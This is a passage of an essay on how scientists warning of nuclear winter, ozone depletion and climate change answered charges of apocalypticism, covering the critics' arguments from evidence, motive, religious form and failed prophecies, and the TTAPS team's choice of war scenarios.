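# How scientists warning of nuclear winter, ozone loss and climate change answered charges of apocalypticism

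## Three warnings of catastrophe and what became of them

Nuclear winter, ozone loss and climate change are dangers to the whole planet that scientists predicted by calculation before anyone had observed them. In 1974 two chemists in California warned that the gases in spray cans would thin the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1983 five atmospheric scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could bring months of cold and darkness to countries that had not been bombed. The warning that carbon dioxide from coal and oil would heat the planet is much older, but it did not become a political issue until the late 1980s.

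The scientists who warned of nuclear winter, ozone loss and climate change all faced the charge of apocalypticism, the belief that a sudden and total catastrophe is near and has been revealed to a few people. Critics said, in effect, that they were presenting prophecy as evidence. Some critics had a product or a weapons programme to defend, while others were fellow scientists with sound objections to the models. People who warn about advanced AI (today's frontier systems and the more capable ones likely to follow) now face much the same charge, so the older disputes are of practical interest.

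### Nuclear winter

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires with its flash of heat, and more start in the wreckage left by the blast. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising air carries soot upward. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins roughly 8 to 18 kilometres up depending on latitude, the air grows warmer with height and hardly mixes vertically, so soot can stay for years and block sunlight. Land cools quickly and oceans slowly, rainfall changes within two weeks, and crops fail. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, describes this chain of causes.

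Experts long thought that nuclear war would have only a minor effect on the climate. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Wintry Doom* (2022), an essay for the American Institute of Physics, a National Academy of Sciences panel in 1975 likened the dust and smoke of a nuclear war to those of a large volcanic eruption. The panel judged that the effects "would probably lie within normal global climatic variability", though it did not rule out something worse. Then in 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that dust from an asteroid had darkened the sky and killed the dinosaurs, and sudden global cooling began to seem more plausible. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, went back to the 1975 report and worried that the panel had focused on dust and given too little weight to smoke. He and John Birks published a paper on the smoke in 1982.

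Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan followed with a study, known by their initials as TTAPS, that used a simple climate model to simulate the effects of a range of possible nuclear wars. *Science* published it on 23 December 1983. Sagan, the best-known astronomer in America, had already presented its conclusion to the public on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement that reached more than 10 million people, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Three years later Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson used a better model to argue that the likely result was a ruinous "nuclear fall" rather than an apocalyptic winter.

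The effect of the nuclear winter warnings on policy is hard to establish. No treaty deals with nuclear winter. Smithsonian magazine reports that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev named Sagan as a major influence when he met Ronald Reagan in 1988, but a compliment at a summit is only weak evidence of what influenced Soviet policy. Weart judges in the AIP essay that the warnings probably influenced some policy-makers, "but only some".

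More recent studies have again predicted severe effects, but the science is not settled. Researchers using the far more advanced models of this century found that a full-scale war would bring years of freezing summers and kill perhaps half of humanity. The National Academies committee, which ran no models of its own, was more guarded. It accepted that soot from fires started by nuclear weapons could disrupt climate, oceans and farming, but found large uncertainties at every stage, the greatest being how the fires would behave and how people would respond afterwards. It also observed that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than present stockpiles would allow. The largest of its own four scenarios has 2,000. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), an article on the review for the Arms Control Association, is subtitled "Scientists Are Divided".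 Four decades on, Toon still lectures on the gaps. The notice for his Stanford talk in October 2026, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), lists targets, fuel, smoke, rainout and crop response among the matters still unresolved.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are the gases that once drove spray cans and cooled refrigerators. They are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

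Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is then free to react again. One atom can destroy 100,000 ozone molecules, so even a trace of gas from hairspray could matter to the planet. The loss is worst over Antarctica in spring. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, clouds form in that air, and chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles in ways that speed up ozone destruction.

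Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, of the University of California, Irvine, published the chlorine theory in *Nature* in 1974 and then campaigned for a ban. Many consumers gave up the sprays voluntarily, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. A world agreement came only after a shock in 1985, when British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica that no model had forecast. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after the paper (Wilson and Vasich, 2023, *How UCI saved the ozone layer*), and nearly every country has since ratified it. Production and use of the harmful substances have fallen by more than 95 percent. Rowland and Molina shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Crutzen, whose work on ozone came before the work on nuclear smoke.

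The ozone layer is recovering, but the size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to how fast. NASA (2025) ranked the 2025 hole, which averaged 18.71 million square kilometres at the height of the season, as the fifth-smallest since 1992 but only the 14th-smallest of the 46 in the satellite record from 1979. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex pushed the average up to about 25 million square kilometres, the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring.

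Levels of ozone-depleting substances suggest that the treaty is working, though the 2026 figure alone would suggest that it had failed. Stephen Montzka of NOAA, quoted by Green Matters, says these substances have fallen over Antarctica by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole. Paul Newman, a veteran of NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine were still at that peak, according to NOAA. Scientists at both agencies still expect the layer to recover later this century.

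### Climate change

Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off that energy as infrared radiation, or heat. Carbon dioxide lets most sunlight through but absorbs some of the outgoing heat. When the air contains more of the gas, heat escapes to space from higher, colder air, which radiates less. The Earth then takes in more energy than it gives off until it has warmed enough to restore the balance. A standard approximation for the extra heating is 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts per square metre, where C₀ is the old concentration and C the new one. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each doubling adds about the same amount of heating.

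The carbon dioxide concentration rose from 278 parts per million in 1750 to 426.8 in 2025, according to World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figures that Pan (2026) reported in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By the formula, this rise alone adds about 2.3 watts per square metre of the Earth.

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first calculation of warming from carbon dioxide in 1896 and found that doubling the gas would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. Charles Keeling began continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in Hawaii in 1958. In 1979 a US panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that a doubling would cause 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming. The main public warning came in June 1988, when James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee that the warming had begun. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate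 Change (IPCC) that year to assess the research and signed a framework convention in 1992. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they undertook to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C.

Warnings about climate change have not led to lower emissions. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) put greenhouse gas emissions over the last decade at the equivalent of 54.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, an all-time high, but noted signs that the growth in carbon dioxide emissions is slowing. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 average in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C a decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. At that rate it will pass 1.5 °C around 2030. Warming has sped up recently partly because the air is cleaner and holds fewer of the fine particles that reflect sunlight. In a nuclear winter, smoke particles would have the opposite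 effect, blocking sunlight and cooling the surface much more strongly.

Average temperatures over shorter periods also reflect the weather, so they vary more than the figure for human-caused warming, which is the better one to remember. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) put the average for the first nine months of 2026 at about 1.47 °C above the same baseline. The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026), citing an Agence France-Presse analysis of preliminary data, put November alone at 2.05 °C, making it the first month on record above 2 °C. A very strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, added to that figure. The Paris goals refer to warming over decades, so one hot month does not breach them.

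### What instruments can settle

Ozone loss and warming can be measured as they happen. On 17 October 2026, NOAA scientists at the South Pole recorded 105 Dobson units of ozone overhead, enough to form a layer about a millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. Anyone who doubted Rowland and Molina, or Hansen, could wait for such readings. The readings can also embarrass the scientist who gave the warning, if the forecast was too high or the date too early.

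Nuclear winter has no such record, because only a nuclear war could fully test the theory. Sagan called injury to the atmosphere "an experiment that can be performed once, at most". Scientists can test parts of the theory, such as how high the smoke rises. *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) describes how David Romps of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues estimated the height of the smoke from Hiroshima, the only known nuclear firestorm. The navigator of the *Enola Gay* wrote "CLOUD GONE" 97 minutes after the explosion, when the aircraft was about 750 kilometres away. A military memorandum records that haze, not the curve of the Earth, had ended the crew's view. If so, the top of the cloud was still above the horizon, and the team could calculate its minimum height from geometry and the bending of light in air. After running 100,000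 simulations to allow for errors in position, altitude and weather, they put that minimum at 11.3 kilometres, with 95 percent confidence.

The result counts against the view that such smoke stays low, where rain would soon remove it. It does not show that the soot entered the stratosphere or stayed there, and it concerns one small bomb on a city built largely of wood. The National Academies committee had already cautioned that historical urban fires may be poor guides to modern ones.

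The nuclear winter scientists therefore had to persuade people with models, and unless a nuclear war took place, no later measurement could show whether they were right. Climate scientists can measure today's warming, but their worst forecasts for later in the century remain forecasts. For example, the UN's climate experts expect virtually all warm-water coral reefs to disappear under sustained warming of 2 °C, which nobody can yet check. But climate scientists can point to decades of measured warming when they make such forecasts.

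### Credibility and its signs

Credibility means that other scientists, officials and the public continue to believe what a person or organization says. It is separate from being right, because people can ignore a scientist whose warning is correct or admire one for years whose warning is wrong. The three audiences can also disagree about whom to believe, so credibility with each needs its own observable sign.

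Other scientists can judge a warning by whether reviewers who had no hand in the original work later endorsed it. Rowland and Molina received the clearest endorsement, through a Nobel Prize and decades of ozone assessments. The IPCC's reports endorse the central claim about carbon dioxide. The 2025 review partly endorsed TTAPS, taking the mechanism seriously but leaving the size of the effect open.

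The sign that officials believed a warning is their use of the finding in policy, whether in a law, a treaty or a negotiating position. But policy also depends on the cost of acting, so stronger action on CFCs than on fossil fuels does not prove that governments believed the chemists more than the climate scientists. Substitutes for CFCs existed or were within reach when governments acted. Fossil fuels run most of the world's economy, and emissions have reached record levels even under governments that endorse the IPCC's findings line by line.

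Surveys of trust are the measure of the public's response. Pollsters regularly ask about climate scientists, but they had much less reason to ask about two chemists in 1974 or about Sagan's co-authors, so in those cases this section relies on behaviour instead. According to Wilson and Vasich, Joan Rowland searched the house and threw out every spray can on the evening Rowland explained the results at home. Many strangers later did the same, which is good evidence both that they believed the warning and that switching deodorants took little effort.

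## Working out what the charge of apocalypticism claims

Critics were accusing scientists of preaching doom before anyone had warned about spray cans or nuclear smoke. In 1970 Britain's Chief Alkali Inspectors, who policed industrial air pollution, attacked "prophets of doom" in their annual report, according to Barr's *World's end* (1970), a book review in the Spectator. In February 1971 John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, wrote an editorial on carbon dioxide called "The Great Greenhouse Scare", according to *February 19, 1971* (2024), a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays. In 1972 Maddox published *The Doomsday Syndrome*, a book attacking ecologists who predicted famine and the exhaustion of resources.

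A critic who calls a scientist a prophet of doom may be making any of five claims: that the evidence is weak, that the scientist has a political or personal motive, that the warning resembles a religious story about the end of the world, that earlier prophecies of doom failed, or that the real aim is to promote a policy. Any of these can be true while the others are false. Project Syndicate's *The Apocalyptic Mind*, for instance, accepts that climate change is real but objects to apocalyptic thinking about it. A scientist who mistakes one claim for another will give a useless answer, such as explaining atmospheric chemistry to a critic who suspects the scientist's motives.

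### Evidence, motive and policy

Of the five claims, only the claim that the evidence is weak bears directly on whether the harm will come. A critic can establish it by finding a bad measurement, an omitted process or an assumption that largely determines the result. The relevant reply is a better calculation, new data or a concession.

Howard Maccabee, a radiation physician with a doctorate in nuclear engineering and medical physics, raised several objections of this kind in *Nuclear Winter*, a 1985 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The TTAPS team's baseline case was a war of 10,400 explosions totalling 5,000 megatons. The team calculated that land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere would average −23 °C after three weeks. Its model spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start. Maccabee objected that real smoke is patchy and so lets more light through.

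He was right. The share of direct sunlight that gets through smoke is e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, measures how strongly the smoke blocks light. An even layer with τ = 2 lets through about 14 percent. If the same smoke covers only half the sky, its optical depth there doubles to 4. The covered half then lets through about 2 percent and the clear half 100 percent, for an average of 51 percent.

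Maccabee also complained that the model left out the oceans, which hold enough heat to warm the air over nearby land. Schneider and Thompson's later model included the oceans and produced the milder "nuclear fall". Maccabee also cited the eruption of Tambora in 1815, which put about 200 million tons of particles into the stratosphere and cooled the hemisphere by only 0.4 to 0.7 °C. This argument was weaker because, as he had himself explained, soot absorbs sunlight while ordinary dust mostly scatters it.

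Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, took a harder line in a 2003 lecture at Caltech, *Aliens Cause Global Warming*. He compared the TTAPS calculation to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of communicating civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying a string of guesses. The comparison has some force, because if five numbers are each uncertain by a factor of two, their product can be wrong by a factor of 32. But TTAPS had modelled at least 18 different war scenarios to see whether the conclusion held when the assumptions changed. Crichton also went too far in calling the remaining variables "simply unknowable", as researchers have since used a navigator's log to set a minimum height for the Hiroshima smoke.

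The ozone dispute produced both good and bad arguments for doubting the warnings. *Stratospheric Ozone Doubts*, a guest comment, accepted the Antarctic hole but questioned the global losses that a scientific panel had announced in March 1988, citing the quality of the data and the difficulty of removing natural variation. More measurements could settle both questions. Dixy Lee Ray, a zoologist who had chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission and governed Washington state, instead pointed to natural sources of chlorine such as volcanoes. Donella Meadows replied that volcanoes emit hydrochloric acid, which dissolves in water and soon washes out in rain, whereas CFCs do not dissolve and can reach the stratosphere. Meadows had co-written *The Limits to Growth*, a favourite target of people who complain about doomsayers, but her reputation had no bearing on whether this chemistry was correct.

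Ray made a separate complaint about motive. In C-SPAN's television interview *Trashing the Planet* (1991), she said that the most radical environmental leaders were working, mostly on purpose, to tear down industrial society, though she exempted ordinary members of conservation groups. Other critics suspect a financial motive. Reason's *Apocalypse Whenever* says, "Bad news is profitable news", and Crichton thought researchers won grants by delivering the findings their funders wanted.

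Letters, payments tied to a result or a habit of hiding unwelcome data would support such a claim. A scientist can answer it by disclosing interests and by letting people who do not share them repeat the work. Crichton proposed something similar in his lecture. He wanted an institute to pool money from industry, government and charities so that researchers would not know who was funding them, and to have separate teams check every result. This was a good idea, whether or not the rest of the lecture was right.

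Proving that someone had a motive for reporting a finding does not show whether the finding is correct. Maccabee had been president of Doctors for Disaster Preparedness until 1984, and the *Reason* article called for more spending on civil defence, but that interest has no bearing on the heat capacity of the oceans.

Critics who claim that the real aim is a policy often make the claim about motive too, but a sincere scientist can also push a remedy that the evidence does not support. Crichton called nuclear winter a meaningless formula "tricked out with bad science, for policy ends". Ray went further in a 1992 address in Zurich, *Global Warming and Other Environmental Myths* (1993), saying that the leaders of the 1992 Earth Summit wanted world government and expected fear of environmental crises, "real or contrived", to secure obedience. *Prophets of doom in high places* (Vegter, 2016) likewise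 called predictions of disaster a means of expanding government power.

To support this claim, a critic could show that the scientist wanted the policy before making the discovery and would still want it if the discovery proved wrong. A critic could also show that the policy does not follow from the finding, for which Maccabee's article is useful. Sagan concluded from nuclear winter that the world should cut its arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons. Maccabee started from the same mechanism, smoke from burning cities, but concluded that planners should aim at military sites, replace older bombs with smaller and more accurate ones, and build shelters. Their disagreement was about strategy. A scientist facing the policy claim should therefore state the finding separately from the remedy and admit that other remedies exist.

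### The argument from form

The best-known version of the religious charge is a second speech by Crichton, *Remarks to the Commonwealth Club* (2003), which called environmentalism a remapping of Judeo-Christian myth. In his account, unspoiled nature is Eden, pollution is the fall, a judgement day awaits all "energy sinners", sustainability is salvation and organic food is communion. Ray's *Who's To Blame When The Public Misunderstands Science?* had already made the same comparison. Ray wrote that preachers once threatened people with the sulphurous fires of hell, and that environmentalists now threaten them with the sulphurous effluents of industry. Ray called the ozone hole "the most recent scare".

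As comedy this works well. As an argument it needs three steps:

1. This warning resembles millenarian belief, the belief that the present order will soon end and give way to a transformed world.
2. Millenarian beliefs have been false.
3. Therefore this warning is probably false.

The resemblance is looser than Crichton suggested. Crockford (2021), in *Environmental Millenarianism*, reports five marks that the political scientist Martha Lee found in the early Earth First!, a radical wilderness movement of the 1980s. Its members expected an imminent apocalypse that would end industrial capitalism, saw themselves as an elect who understood what was coming, and believed that the final stage of history would follow and would be a golden age. By contrast, Rowland and Molina wanted a different propellant in hairspray, and TTAPS described a catastrophe with no elect and no golden age after it. Ben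 Landau-Taylor, who scorns most such warnings in his 2026 Palladium essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, also sets millenarian movements apart, because they look forward to a utopia rather than to destruction.

Crichton's comparison fits Sagan's manner much better than it fits the chemists'. Lynda Walsh, a scholar of rhetoric who wrote *Scientists as Prophets* (2013), points out that Sagan opened the last episode of the television series *Cosmos* by reading from Deuteronomy, where God sets life and death before the people and tells them to choose life. For Walsh, a prophet's work is to turn a public crisis into certainty about what people value, so that they can act, more than it is to foretell the future. The founders of the Royal Society claimed that role for science in the seventeenth century, and audiences have expected it of scientists ever since. If Walsh is right, scientists will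 sound like prophets as readily when their warnings are true as when they are false. Critics could still use her account to argue that an audience that wants certainty may accept more of it than the evidence provides.

M. Jimmie Killingsworth and Jacqueline Palmer reached a related view in *Millennial Ecology* (1996), an essay on environmental writing from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* to global warming. They read its apocalyptic stories chiefly as attacks on faith in progress and calls for radical change, and warned against taking them as literal forecasts. This approach helps with a polemical book but not with a paper in *Science* that gives a temperature forecast.

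The step from resemblance to falsehood is where the argument is weakest. Bayes' rule gives the condition under which resemblance counts as evidence:

odds that the warning is true, given the resemblance = earlier odds × P(resemblance | true) / P(resemblance | false)

Some invented figures show which resemblances a critic should look for. If nine in ten false warnings of catastrophe involve human fault and a call to change course, and nine in ten true ones do too, the fraction is 1 and the resemblance should change nobody's mind. But if six in ten false warnings come from people who treat every objection as a sign of wickedness, against one in ten true warnings, finding that trait should divide the odds that a warning is true by six. Any honest warning about pollution would involve human fault and a call for change, but not indifference to contrary evidence. Crichton therefore had a stronger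 argument when he made such indifference a defining feature of religion than when he compared organic food to a communion wafer.

Rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he arrived at the ring structure of benzene, which is correct, in a reverie about a snake biting its tail. But a claim's origin does matter when a listener has little other evidence. Most people in 1983 could not check a climate model, so they had to judge whether its makers were likely to be right, and a prophetic manner was a fair reason for caution. It was a poor reason for an atmospheric physicist, who could check the model, and in the ozone case it became a poor reason for everyone once instruments in Antarctica had recorded the loss.

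### The argument from failed prophecies

Crichton explained why environmentalists go on predicting disaster after so many mistakes by comparing them to a man whose placard gives the date of the end of the world, and who paints a new date when the old one passes. The mistakes are real. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Vegter, writing for the South African news site Daily Maverick, adds forecasts from the time of the first Earth Day in 1970, including that four billion people would starve in the 1980s and that the world would be 11 degrees colder by 2000. Critics can also be careless with this record. In January 2003 Crichton said Ehrlich had predicted 65 million American deaths, but in September he put the figure at 60 million.

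This argument treats the record of past warnings as a guide to the next one, and it needs no comparison with religion. The approach is sensible if the past warnings are of the same kind as the new one. The argument's strength therefore depends on the comparison class, the set of earlier cases against which a critic judges the new one.

The critics' case is strongest when they compare a warning with the same person's earlier forecasts. Ehrlich, who had wrongly forecast famines, was also the spokesman for the 1983 conference on nuclear winter, and anyone who remembered those forecasts had good reason to discount what he said there. Sagan's later forecast about the smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 also failed. But Ehrlich's record on famine was no reason to doubt Turco's smoke calculations.

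Grouping predictions by subject matter can mislead unless the same mechanism underlies them all. In *The Numbers Game*, the population chapter of *The Doomsday Syndrome*, for example, Maddox argued that social forces would slow the growth of the fastest-growing populations and that the next few decades would probably be "decades of plenty". These forecasts were testable and held up well. World population has more than doubled since then without the general famine that Ehrlich expected. But Maddox's suspicion of doom served him badly on carbon dioxide. According to All Our Yesterdays, he was still accusing people of "jumping the greenhouse gun" in 1988.

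Shortages of food and other resources tend to correct themselves, because rising prices reward farmers who grow more and miners who find more. *The Doomsday Myth*, a book described by the Hoover Institution, uses this to explain why no nation has ever fallen for lack of a resource. But a thinning ozone layer does not raise the price of hairspray, and a buildup of carbon dioxide does not raise the price of fuel. The reassuring record of resource forecasts therefore gives little guidance on either problem.

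At the other extreme, a critic can make the class so broad that it includes everything. Time's *Armageddon seems to be just a payday away* listed aerosol cans, whose CFCs were a real danger, beside killer bees, flying saucers and mutated praying mantises as possible ends of the world. Landau-Taylor gives a more careful list, from the bombers of the 1930s through overpopulation and nuclear winter to artificial intelligence, and concedes that each case must be judged on its technical merits.

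Two kinds of case distort any such list. The first is a warning that leads people to prevent the harm, as they did by replacing CFCs after governments acted on the chemists' warning. A false alarm warns of harm that would not have come even if nothing had been done, so the CFC warning does not count as one. Ehrlich cannot use this defence for the 1970s, because he had said that no action would help. The second is a forecast of human extinction, which could never be listed as a success because nobody would be left to record it. Maddox saw a version of this weakness in his own camp. In *Doom merchants* (1975), he complained that optimists often argue only that society has survived every year so far. He preferred to ask whether the resources then available would last the next decade or the next few.

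It would be fairer to class the three warnings with other published calculations of physical harm from a named cause. Measurements have confirmed the ozone loss and the warming, though often not the early numbers, and nuclear winter remains untested. That record does not support presuming that such warnings are false, but it is a tiny sample of famous cases, and people forget the calculations of harms that never occurred.

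An undated prophecy raises a different difficulty. Law & Liberty's *Paul Ehrlich's False Gospel* observes that a prophet who sets no time limit can answer every year of good news with "not yet". A prediction with a deadline can embarrass the scientist who makes it, but it helps everyone else by letting them check whether it came true.

### A checklist for warnings

The Spectator Australia's *New prophets of doom* (2018) defines prophecies as categorical statements about the future, with no ifs or qualifications. Someone giving a conditional warning, by contrast, predicts harm if people keep to a named course and holds that they can avoid it by changing course. Stephen O'Leary, a scholar of rhetoric, made a similar distinction within religious writing in *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994). He distinguished a tragic version of the end-time story, in which evil is guilt and the end is fixed, from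 a comic version, in which evil is error and people can see their mistake and correct it.

Five questions help distinguish a conditional warning from a millenarian prophecy, and the table applies them to three statements. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), Rowland and Molina predicted that rising CFC levels could reduce stratospheric ozone by 7 to 13 percent over the next century. Maccabee quotes Ehrlich as telling the 1983 conference that there was "simply no question" that a nuclear war of any size would be catastrophic in the long term, and that there was no need to wait for more research. According to Crockford's summary, climate models forecast 3.7 to 4.8 °C of warming by the end of this century if the world takes no significant action.

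| Question | Ozone: Rowland and Molina | Nuclear winter: Ehrlich | Climate: models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people avoid the harm by changing a named course? | Yes, by cutting CFCs | Yes, by avoiding nuclear war | Yes, by cutting emissions |
| Can outsiders check the mechanism? | Yes, in the laboratory | Partly, with models and data from fires | Yes, in the laboratory and the air |
| Does the speaker allow that evidence could change the forecast? | Yes, it gives a measurable loss | No, he dismisses further research | Yes, it gives a temperature and a date |
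| Does the harm come in degrees? | Yes | No, any war brings catastrophe | Yes |
| Does the story do without an elect and a golden age? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ehrlich states a conditional warning with a prophet's certainty. The fault is in the wording, since the TTAPS baseline case describes the same danger and specifies the size of the war, the temperature and the number of weeks. Crockford makes the opposite mistake soon after the climate forecast, hedging the claim that warming above 4 °C "could end all human life on earth" but giving no mechanism.

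A warning can pass all five questions and still contain a wrong number. Estimates of ozone loss rose and fell for a decade after Rowland and Molina's paper. By 1984, Reason notes, the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that total ozone might even increase by 1 percent. The British team reported the ozone hole the following year.

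## Choosing the scenario and the standard of evidence

Nobody can calculate the effects of nuclear war in general, so the TTAPS team had to specify particular wars, with a certain number of bombs of certain sizes on certain targets, and pick one as the baseline, or reference, case. They could instead have led with the worst case they thought possible. They also had to decide how much evidence they needed before telling anyone. Critics attacked both decisions, but were more successful against the choice of scenarios.

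### Sagan's rule

Sagan began *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article in the winter 1983 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, by saying that apocalyptic predictions, including his team's, must meet "higher standards of evidence than do assertions on other matters" to be taken seriously. He wrote that some policy-makers dismissed talk of human extinction as alarmist and thought it unwise to frighten the public.

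He opened the article with warnings from nuclear physicists whose politics differed widely. Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, had written in 1947 that an atomic war might endanger human survival. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet one and later became a dissident, had warned in 1983 that all-out war might destroy humanity as a species. The quotations showed that people outside the peace movement also worried about extinction, but they were not evidence of how much smoke a war would make, which was the point in dispute.

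The scientific review carried more weight. Almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 22–26 April 1983 for two workshops, one on climate and one on biology. Norman Myers wrote in *The Long-term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1984) that about a dozen came from other countries, including the Soviet Union, and that further appraisal over the summer led to refinements. Myers was not a neutral source, since he co-authored the biology paper that came out of the meeting. Still, the review helped the scientists' standing. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* quoted Randall Kehler, who coordinated the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, as saying the work "cannot be written off as the rhetoric of antinuke activists".

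Sagan consulted likely opponents too. He thanked 34 people, including Teller and the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter, for discussing the *Foreign Affairs* article or reviewing an earlier version. Even so, Teller later argued in public that the claims were exaggerated.

The reviewers caught at least one mistake. Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist who published a study of the dispute in 1988, learned of it from Michael MacCracken, a climate modeller at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. The TTAPS draft assumed a baseline war of 10,000 megatons (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT). After receiving comments, the team corrected the density of the smoke by a factor of two and also cut the baseline to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted consequences stayed the same. A sceptic could fairly ask whether the team would have changed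 the baseline if the correction had gone the other way, though there may have been nothing wrong with the change, since many earlier studies had assumed wars of 5,000 to 7,000 megatons.

### Four wars and their smoke

According to Sagan, the team ran several dozen scenarios and considered a range of values for each important quantity. In "nominal" cases they used the values they thought most probable, and in "severe" cases they used worse values that they still found plausible. He presented five cases in the article, including these four:

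| War | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry | Result for the Northern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 megatons, baseline | 10,400 | 20% | Land at about −23 °C; daylight at a few percent of normal |
| 100 megatons, cities only | 1,000 | 100% | Land cools as sharply as in the baseline case but recovers within 300 days |
| 3,000 megatons, military targets only, no smoke | 2,250 | 0% | Land cools by something like 10 °C |
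| 10,000 megatons, "severe" | 16,160 | 15% | Worse than the baseline; daylight at about 0.1% of normal |

The 100-megaton war has only 2 percent of the baseline's explosive power, yet it chills the land as much. The reason is that smoke matters far more than yield. In a TTAPS scenario with dust but no smoke, the temperature fell by at most 7 °C, according to Barbara Levi and Tony Rothman (1985), in *Nuclear Winter: A Matter of Degrees*, a review for *Physics Today*. They explained that the quantity of smoke is a product of four factors:

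smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × fraction of fuel that becomes smoke × fraction of smoke that escapes the rain

For the outer parts of cities in the baseline case, the team used values of 228,000 square kilometres, 1.5 grams per square centimetre, 0.045 and 0.75. Their product is about 115 million tonnes of smoke, more than half the scenario's total.

Levi and Rothman gave each factor a range, treated every value within it as equally likely, and found that the total amount of smoke could be anywhere from 4 to 318 million tonnes. An amount near the bottom of that range might even warm the ground slightly. A modeller could therefore choose a reasonable value for each factor and get results that showed a nuclear winter or results that didn't.

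The same difficulty divides researchers today. In 2018 a team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan, using the same attack and climate model as an earlier group. The earlier group had found global cooling that reached 1.6 °C after five years, but the Los Alamos team found no nuclear winter. The scenario also includes the fires, and the two teams made different assumptions about how much fuel a city holds and whether a firestorm would form. That was the main reason they disagreed about how high the smoke would rise, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a 2024 review by Scouras, Ice and Proper for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. A third team, at Livermore, found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the earlier group's.

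### Martin's critique

Martin argued that the TTAPS paper and the biology paper "push" readers towards the worst case through their technical assumptions. He did not claim that nuclear winter was false, and he thought the critics selected their evidence in much the same way.

He began with the baseline and complained that TTAPS gave no detailed strategic reason for any of its wars. He wrote that a cynic might say their key characteristic was producing enough smoke. Sagan did give reasons in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that most military planners doubted anyone could contain a small nuclear war, and that many military and industrial targets are in or near cities.

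Those are reasons to expect a large war, but they do not show that it would burn 240,000 square kilometres of city, as the baseline assumed. Levi and Rothman treated that area as the upper limit and called it "very improbable". To burn that much, the two sides would have to spread 1,000 megatons evenly over virtually every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed countries. War planners instead aim many warheads at the same place, perhaps 60 at Moscow alone. The baseline was therefore close to a worst case on its most important input. A National Academy of Sciences panel used a similar area, so the TTAPS team was not alone in its choice, but that agreement does not show the assumption was moderate.

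Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had been more open about its choices in its 1979 study, *The Effects of Nuclear War*. The study's first cases were an attack on a single city and a ten-missile attack on oil refineries. The analysts explained that they had chosen the cases mainly to see how the effects varied with the size of an attack and the kind of target.

The 100-megaton case was more misleading than the baseline. Martin noted that people often took it to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities, when it required 1,000 bombs and a vast number of cities, each of just the right size. Sagan had encouraged the mistake by writing that the centres of 100 cities were burning. Levi and Rothman estimated that the fires would have to consume about a tenth of the urban area of some 1,000 cities, with a combined population of more than 500 million. They also found that the team had doubled its figures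 for fuel density and the size of city centres, and more than doubled its figure for smoke emission. Together these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke as the baseline values would have.

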